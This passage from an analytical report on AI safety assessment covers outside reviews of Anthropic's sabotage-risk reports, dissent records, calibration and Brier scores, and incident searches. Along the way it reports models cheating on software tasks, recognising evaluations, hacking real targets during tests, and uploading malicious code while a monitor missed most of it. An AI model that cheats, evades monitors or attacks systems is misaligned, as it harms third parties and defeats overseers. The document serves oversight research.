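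Interpretability evidence could have helped here, since the question is what the model recognises but does not write down. But Anthropic had not made significant use of interpretability tools in auditing Opus 4. METR still thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals, because its abilities were limited and earlier models had not caused problems of this kind.

The review also uncovered a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the report and acknowledged that it had discovered internal miscommunication about this only because of METR's questions.

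### How the Opus 4.6 review compares

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. The overall verdict barely changed, but METR was less sure of the reasons for it.

| | Opus 4, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible |
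| Claim that the model could not hide what it was doing | Mostly agreed, for complex tasks | Uncertain whether it could hide misaligned goals from the assessment |
| Evaluation awareness | One of three significant issues | Part of the main disagreement |
| Important source of reassurance | Limited abilities and experience with earlier models | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| Anthropic's changes to the review | None | METR reworded one minor issue |

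METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, but it did not accept that the assessment would have detected such goals if the model had them. METR had seen misconduct that the assessment missed, such as cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

The reassurance from public use came after the launch, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model. METR also started its official review only after the launch. Outside reviewers can affect a release only if they see the evidence while the company can still delay it.

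The review also includes a small example of dissent disappearing. Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees as evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. In the final results, none of them believed that the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

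The people who gave worrying answers may have misunderstood the question. But METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and was very unsure how much this mattered. Following up only with them also means that corrections can only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic could have followed up with all 16 people and included both sets of answers in the risk report.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, and recommends the earlier version. The later version lists the two significant issues and six minor ones that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report, so readers can see which objections led to changes.

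### What reviewers may see and say

In both reviews, METR had to accept limits on what it could publish. Anthropic made five redactions to the public report on Opus 4.6, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR saw the full text and could comment on the redactions. It judged them acceptable, although it thought Anthropic could have revealed some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* adds that technical employees could also read the redacted passages, so many people could have noticed a misleading redaction.

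Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review of Opus 4.6. The veto could have kept an unfavourable review from appearing, but it doesn't make a favourable one less informative if the reviewers write what they would have written without it. METR reduced the risk of a review being suppressed unnoticed by getting permission to say publicly that one was under way, so that people would notice if none came out. Reviewers might also soften their criticism to avoid a veto or to be invited back, which is harder to see. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

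The developer also chooses most of the evidence an outside reviewer sees. The Senate Intelligence Committee had the same difficulty in 2003. Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) recounts that the agencies first handed over about 15,000 pages underlying their assessments. When the committee's staff asked months later for intelligence that contradicted those assessments, the agencies found six more volumes of supporting material before they delivered the contrary evidence. An outside reviewer of an AI model should therefore ask at the start for the developer's log of every search it ran.

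Even then, reviewers may be unable to check what they receive. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into Opus 4. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence about a large company.

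*Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's work in which reviewers had even less access. The company did little more than clarify its main claim and comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, a sensible way to stop one confident reviewer from setting the agenda.

### Employees and auditors

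Employees know far more than outside reviewers, but the usual reporting channels cover only some of their concerns. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during the pilot, staff could anonymously report possible breaches. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a route to the board if a report concerned the officer in charge of the policy. It told METR that this process covered the pilot report and that nobody had reported a breach related to sabotage risk.

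That answer is only mildly reassuring, because a researcher may think that the company followed every rule and still misjudged the evidence, which leaves no breach to report. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Outsiders can't tell from a news report what evidence these employees had or how likely they thought serious harm was. The companies' executives may not know either, unless someone has asked the employees to write it down.

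Six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so some auditors may start before they know what to audit against. The companies will also be hiring these auditors, whereas METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic in the pilot. The auditors would be more independent if they had a fixed term, a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and the right to tell the board and the public if the company refuses a request for evidence.

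### A useful dissent record

A later reader learns almost nothing from the sentence "Some researchers had concerns." Suppose the assessors in the opening case put the probability of a serious hidden problem at about 10% and recommend a limited release, but the researcher who trained the probe disagrees.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The probability that the model has a serious hidden tendency to deceive its users is about 10%. |
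| Evidence read differently | The probe flagged two of 20 models that the team considers sound. The team calls these false alarms. The dissenter thinks both models really are deceptive. The dissenter also expects that a flawed model would recognise the behavioural audit. |
| Dissenter's own probability | About 30% |
| Test that would settle it | Two people outside the team compare what the two models told users with records of what they did. This takes three days. |
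| What each result would mean | If both models are sound, the dissenter's estimate falls to 13%, low enough for limited release. If both are deceptive, the team's estimate rises to about 23%, where limited release is no better than holding. |
| Decision-maker's written answer | "We will wait three days for the test. If both models are deceptive, we will hold this version." |

The dissenter reached 30% with the same calculation the team used to reach 10%, but excluded the two disputed models. Without them, the probe has produced no false alarms in 18 tests, so its estimated false alarm rate falls from 14% to 5% and its alarm is much stronger evidence.

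The decision-maker should have to answer a dissent even when rejecting it, with a reason that addresses the disputed evidence. "Leadership considered all views" would not be enough. Every later summary of the assessment should give the dissenter's probability beside the team's, in wording the dissenter has agreed to. The company could withhold the dissenter's name from most readers, since some people won't voice disagreement if it might damage their careers.

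### When dissent should delay a release

A disagreement justifies a delay if resolving it could change the decision and somebody can resolve it in a reasonable time. If the dissenter's estimate had been 13% from the start, both sides would have favoured limited release, and the company could have recorded the objection and gone ahead.

At 30%, limited release would lose an average of 0.09*B*, where *B* is the benefit of releasing a sound model. A three-day delay would lose less than 0.01*B*, so the company should wait if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the dissenter is right. When no test is available, the decision-maker has to choose between the estimates or pick an option acceptable under both.

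Giving every dissenter a veto would block too many sound models. Suppose ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound model. If any one of them could block a release, they would block 65% of sound models. Requiring two objections would cut that to 26%, but it would also let through some flawed models when only one reviewer had recognized the flaw.

People could also misuse a veto to delay a rival team's launch or win an unrelated argument. A company could abuse the arrangement by giving the veto to people who depend on its goodwill, then presenting their silence as approval.

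A limited right to pause avoids most of these problems. Any assessor could pause a release for up to five working days by filing a record that names a test, but only once for each piece of disputed evidence. A longer delay would need support from the board or from a second person who had independently reached a similar estimate. An executive who wanted to release the model before the test finished would have to sign the written answer.

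## Measuring whether past judgements were calibrated

The team in the opening case put the probability of a serious hidden problem at about 10%, and the dissenter at about 30%. If the model later turns out to be deceptive, that won't prove the team wrong, because things with a 10% probability happen one time in ten. To find out whose probabilities deserve more trust, the company needs a record of many judgements and their outcomes.

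### Calibration and the Brier score

Assessors are calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the events they call 50% likely happen about half the time, and so on. An assessor can be calibrated without being able to tell which models are flawed. Suppose Ana assesses 30 models, six of which turn out to be flawed, and gives each one a 20% probability of being flawed. She is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates can't help anyone decide which models to release.

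The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. It is the average of

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0.

| Assessor | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all 30 models | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for ten models, five of them flawed; 5% for the other 20, one of them flawed | 0.115 |
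| Clara | 90% for the same ten models as Ben; 0% for the other 20 | 0.17 |

Clara separated the models exactly as well as Ben did, but she exaggerated so much that she scored worse than Ana. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

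Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall rate, as Ana did. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate flawed models from sound ones. Ben and Clara both have a discrimination of 0.045, but Ben's calibration error is 0 and Clara's is 0.055.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that a model has a 10% chance of being flawed can expect to score 0.09 by saying 10% and 0.10 by saying 0%, and lower scores are better.

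Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that a weather forecaster can score well more easily in Phoenix than in St. Louis, where the weather varies more. If only one model in 100 is flawed, an assessor who calls every model sound will score 0.01, which looks excellent. A developer should therefore compare its assessors' scores with the score someone would get by always stating the overall rate of flawed models for the same set.

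### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, and subject experts determined what had happened. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the overall rate at which the forecast events occurred.

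Their main error was underconfidence. When they said 75%, something closer to 90% would have been more accurate. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that making all the forecasts more extreme reduced the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. They chose the size of the adjustment using the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The adjustment also turned 90% into 100%, which would be reckless for a safety claim.

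Tetlock and Mellers argue that the conditions were favourable. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and the analysts answered more than half of them almost perfectly. Experts rated the questions' difficulty after the fact, when an outcome can seem more predictable than it was. A follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found good calibration and underconfidence, with no sign that easy topics explained the result.

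These studies show that people can make well-calibrated short-range judgements about complicated matters, but not that AI developers do. Mandel and Barnes explain that intelligence agencies rarely score their judgements because analysts seldom use numbers, nobody routinely tracks the outcomes, and people may fear what the scores would reveal. All three reasons could easily apply to an AI company.

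### What forecasting tournaments found

Beginning in 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments by the winning team. The team randomly assigned people to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability or none, and to work alone or in groups. The scores below are for forecasts made during the second year, in the middle of the period a question was open. They are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, so they need to be halved before they are compared with the Canadian figures.

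| Forecasters | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The researchers also put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters in elite teams, which scored 0.19. Their members had already shown unusual skill, so we can't tell from the score how much working together helped. But they continued to do well in the second year, which suggests that their success wasn't mostly luck. An AI company could reasonably give more weight to assessors with good records, once those records are long enough.

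Combining forecasts also helped. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning team pooled many people's forecasts, weighted them by past accuracy and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense if people have different information. If three assessors start from 50% and each reaches 70% using separate evidence, their combined evidence supports about 93%, but it supports only 70% if they all read the same probe scores. Assessors at one company share much of their evidence, so the company should be cautious about using this step.

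Friedman and colleagues also used 888,328 forecasts to test whether precise numbers are more accurate than coarse ones. Rounding the forecasts to the seven bands in Directive 203 made accuracy about 1% worse on the median question. Rounding to three levels, such as low, medium and high, made it 7% worse. For the top 2% of forecasters, accuracy was 2% worse with seven bands and 55% worse with three levels. Coarse labels therefore lose the most information when the assessors are good.

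The tournaments asked only about future events that judges could verify, usually within a few months. Whether a model has a hidden aim is a question about the present, like whether a country has a secret weapons programme, and the answer may never become known.

### Why release judgements are hard to score

Catastrophes are too rare to show which assessor is right. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% per release and another puts it at 1%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of no catastrophe in ten releases, and the second implies about 90%. Ten safe releases are therefore only weak evidence about which assessor is right.

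A company may never discover a hidden flaw in a model. If it records every model without a known problem as sound, assessors who always give a low probability of a flaw will seem more accurate than they are. The record should include an "unknown" category, even though this leaves fewer forecasts to score.

When a company holds back a model, it learns little about the harm the model would have done, so an overcautious assessor may never discover the mistake. Safeguards cause a similar problem. Mandel and Barnes observe that a doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to question the original forecast, because the treatment may have changed the outcome. Similarly, if a company expects a model to misbehave and adds monitoring that prevents it, the lack of harm doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

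### Forecasts that can be scored

A company can still score smaller judgements that bear on the release decision. The most useful source of these judgements is a blind audit that mixes flawed models with sound ones. Auditors estimate the probability that each model is flawed before they learn the answer. Some of the sound models should have had harmless extra training. Otherwise, auditors could identify the flawed ones by signs of retraining alone. The automated investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench already keeps a running log of its hypotheses, so it could attach a probability to each one.

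Good calibration in such an exercise won't carry over directly to real models. If half the models in the exercise are flawed but only 5% of real ones are, auditors who judge real models the same way will greatly overestimate the chance that each is flawed. The company can combine the detection and false alarm rates measured in the exercise with a more realistic prior, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

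Assessors can also forecast what the next audit will find. In August, METR (2026) wrote in *Update on Security at METR* that an initial scan had produced no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. The wording is careful, but it gives no probability to score. If METR had written "There is a 10% chance that the full scan will find at least one case," it could have scored that forecast within weeks or months.

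Predictions about behaviour after release also need to be scorable. Anthropic wrote in September that the misbehaviour in its hacking tests was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". To score that prediction, we would need a number, a period and a way of counting cases from the company. The counting method can greatly change the score. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software registry, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. A forecast scored with the original monitor could have looked accurate because the monitor missed the misbehaviour.

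For interpretability, the most direct forecast is whether another team will replicate an internal finding. Before a colleague retrains the probe on new examples, each assessor could state the probability that the retrained probe will flag at least half of the same conversations. Assessors would have the result within days, though a successful replication would show only that the finding is stable.

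### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the releases are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so 20 clean releases are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. A shortcut, the rule of three, puts the highest plausible rate after *n* cases without a failure at about 3/*n*, which is 15% here.

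| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the developer would notice every failure. If it noticed only half of them, 20 clean releases would be compatible with a failure rate of 28%. The limits also hold only if future cases resemble past ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

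### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

Anthropic's 2026 search for break-ins during its hacking tests is a rare case where outsiders can see what a search missed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July.

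The company had about 141,000 transcripts to search and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed the set containing the fourth incident. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, missing one despite the large number of transcripts it covered. With so few incidents, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If a perfect search of 141,000 transcripts finds no failures of a given type, the rule of three puts their rate below about one in 47,000, but only for transcripts like those searched.

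The later search covered about 481 million transcripts but closely reviewed only the 2% or so with signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that sabotaged code without using the internet.

A search that finds no failures is evidence only against the kinds of failure it covered and could have detected. A developer can measure detection by planting simulated incidents in the archive before the search begins. If the search finds all of 60 planted incidents, its detection rate for incidents like those is probably at least 95%. To check coverage, someone who didn't design the search should compare the transcripts it examined with a list of every test the company ran.

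The scans that missed the incident searched transcripts without using interpretability tools, so the miss doesn't show whether those tools would have found it. Anthropic later used the tools to study why the models had behaved as they did, and described the results as weak evidence. It trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The company's pre-release audits also failed to warn of such severe misbehaviour, but they combined many methods, so their failure doesn't give a detection rate for any one method.

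### A decision log

Anthropic's reports show why a company should date its judgements and keep the old ones. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. When it replayed the newest model's run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. The company also wrote that it shouldn't have used the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

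Anthropic deserves credit for changing its mind after more work, but the July judgements included no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or reasonable guesses that turned out wrong. Reviewers can't reliably infer the probabilities later. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a commentary on a comparison of forecasting methods, discusses an attempt to have readers infer probabilities from the text of intelligence reports. The inferred figures correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so they may have reflected the readers' opinions as much as the reports.

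The company in the opening case could begin with the log below. The forecasts and outcomes are invented.

| Forecast | Team | Dissenter | Who settles it, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two disputed models are sound | 85% | 30% | Two people outside the team, in three days | Yes |
| A retrained probe flags at least half of the same conversations | 70% | 90% | A researcher who hasn't seen the flags, in a week | Yes |
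| An outside auditor confirms a serious lie during limited release | 5% | 20% | The auditor, after 90 days | No |
| The model has a serious hidden tendency to deceive its users | 10% | 30% | Nobody yet | Unknown |

On the three settled forecasts, the team's Brier score is 0.04 and the dissenter's is 0.18. Three forecasts are far too few to conclude that the team has better judgement. If events that an assessor calls 10% likely happen 20% of the time, a standard statistical test would detect the error only about 37% of the time with 20 such forecasts, but about 87% of the time with 100. A log therefore needs many small forecasts, and developers may have to pool their records.

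Each entry should also include the model version, the evidence available at the time, the decision and the reason for it. Someone other than the forecaster should check the forecast's wording beforehand and judge the outcome later. In the Canadian study, about 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event clearly enough.

The log should cover training decisions as well as releases. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic chose it and now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. A log entry could have given the probability that the difference in alignment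 was due to chance and named a further training run to test that.

A company can easily overcorrect after a miss. Tetlock and Mellers describe how intelligence agencies under criticism become quicker or slower to raise the alarm, which replaces one kind of error with another. If a developer lowers its probe's threshold after missing a deceptive model, the probe will catch more deception but also flag more sound models. The log should record false alarms as well as misses, so that the company can tell whether its methods have improved or it has only moved the threshold.

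The Brier score also gives a missed catastrophe the same penalty as an equally confident false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers note that analysts shouldn't expect public praise if their only error was to miss World War III. The company should review every serious miss separately, even if the assessors' average scores are good.
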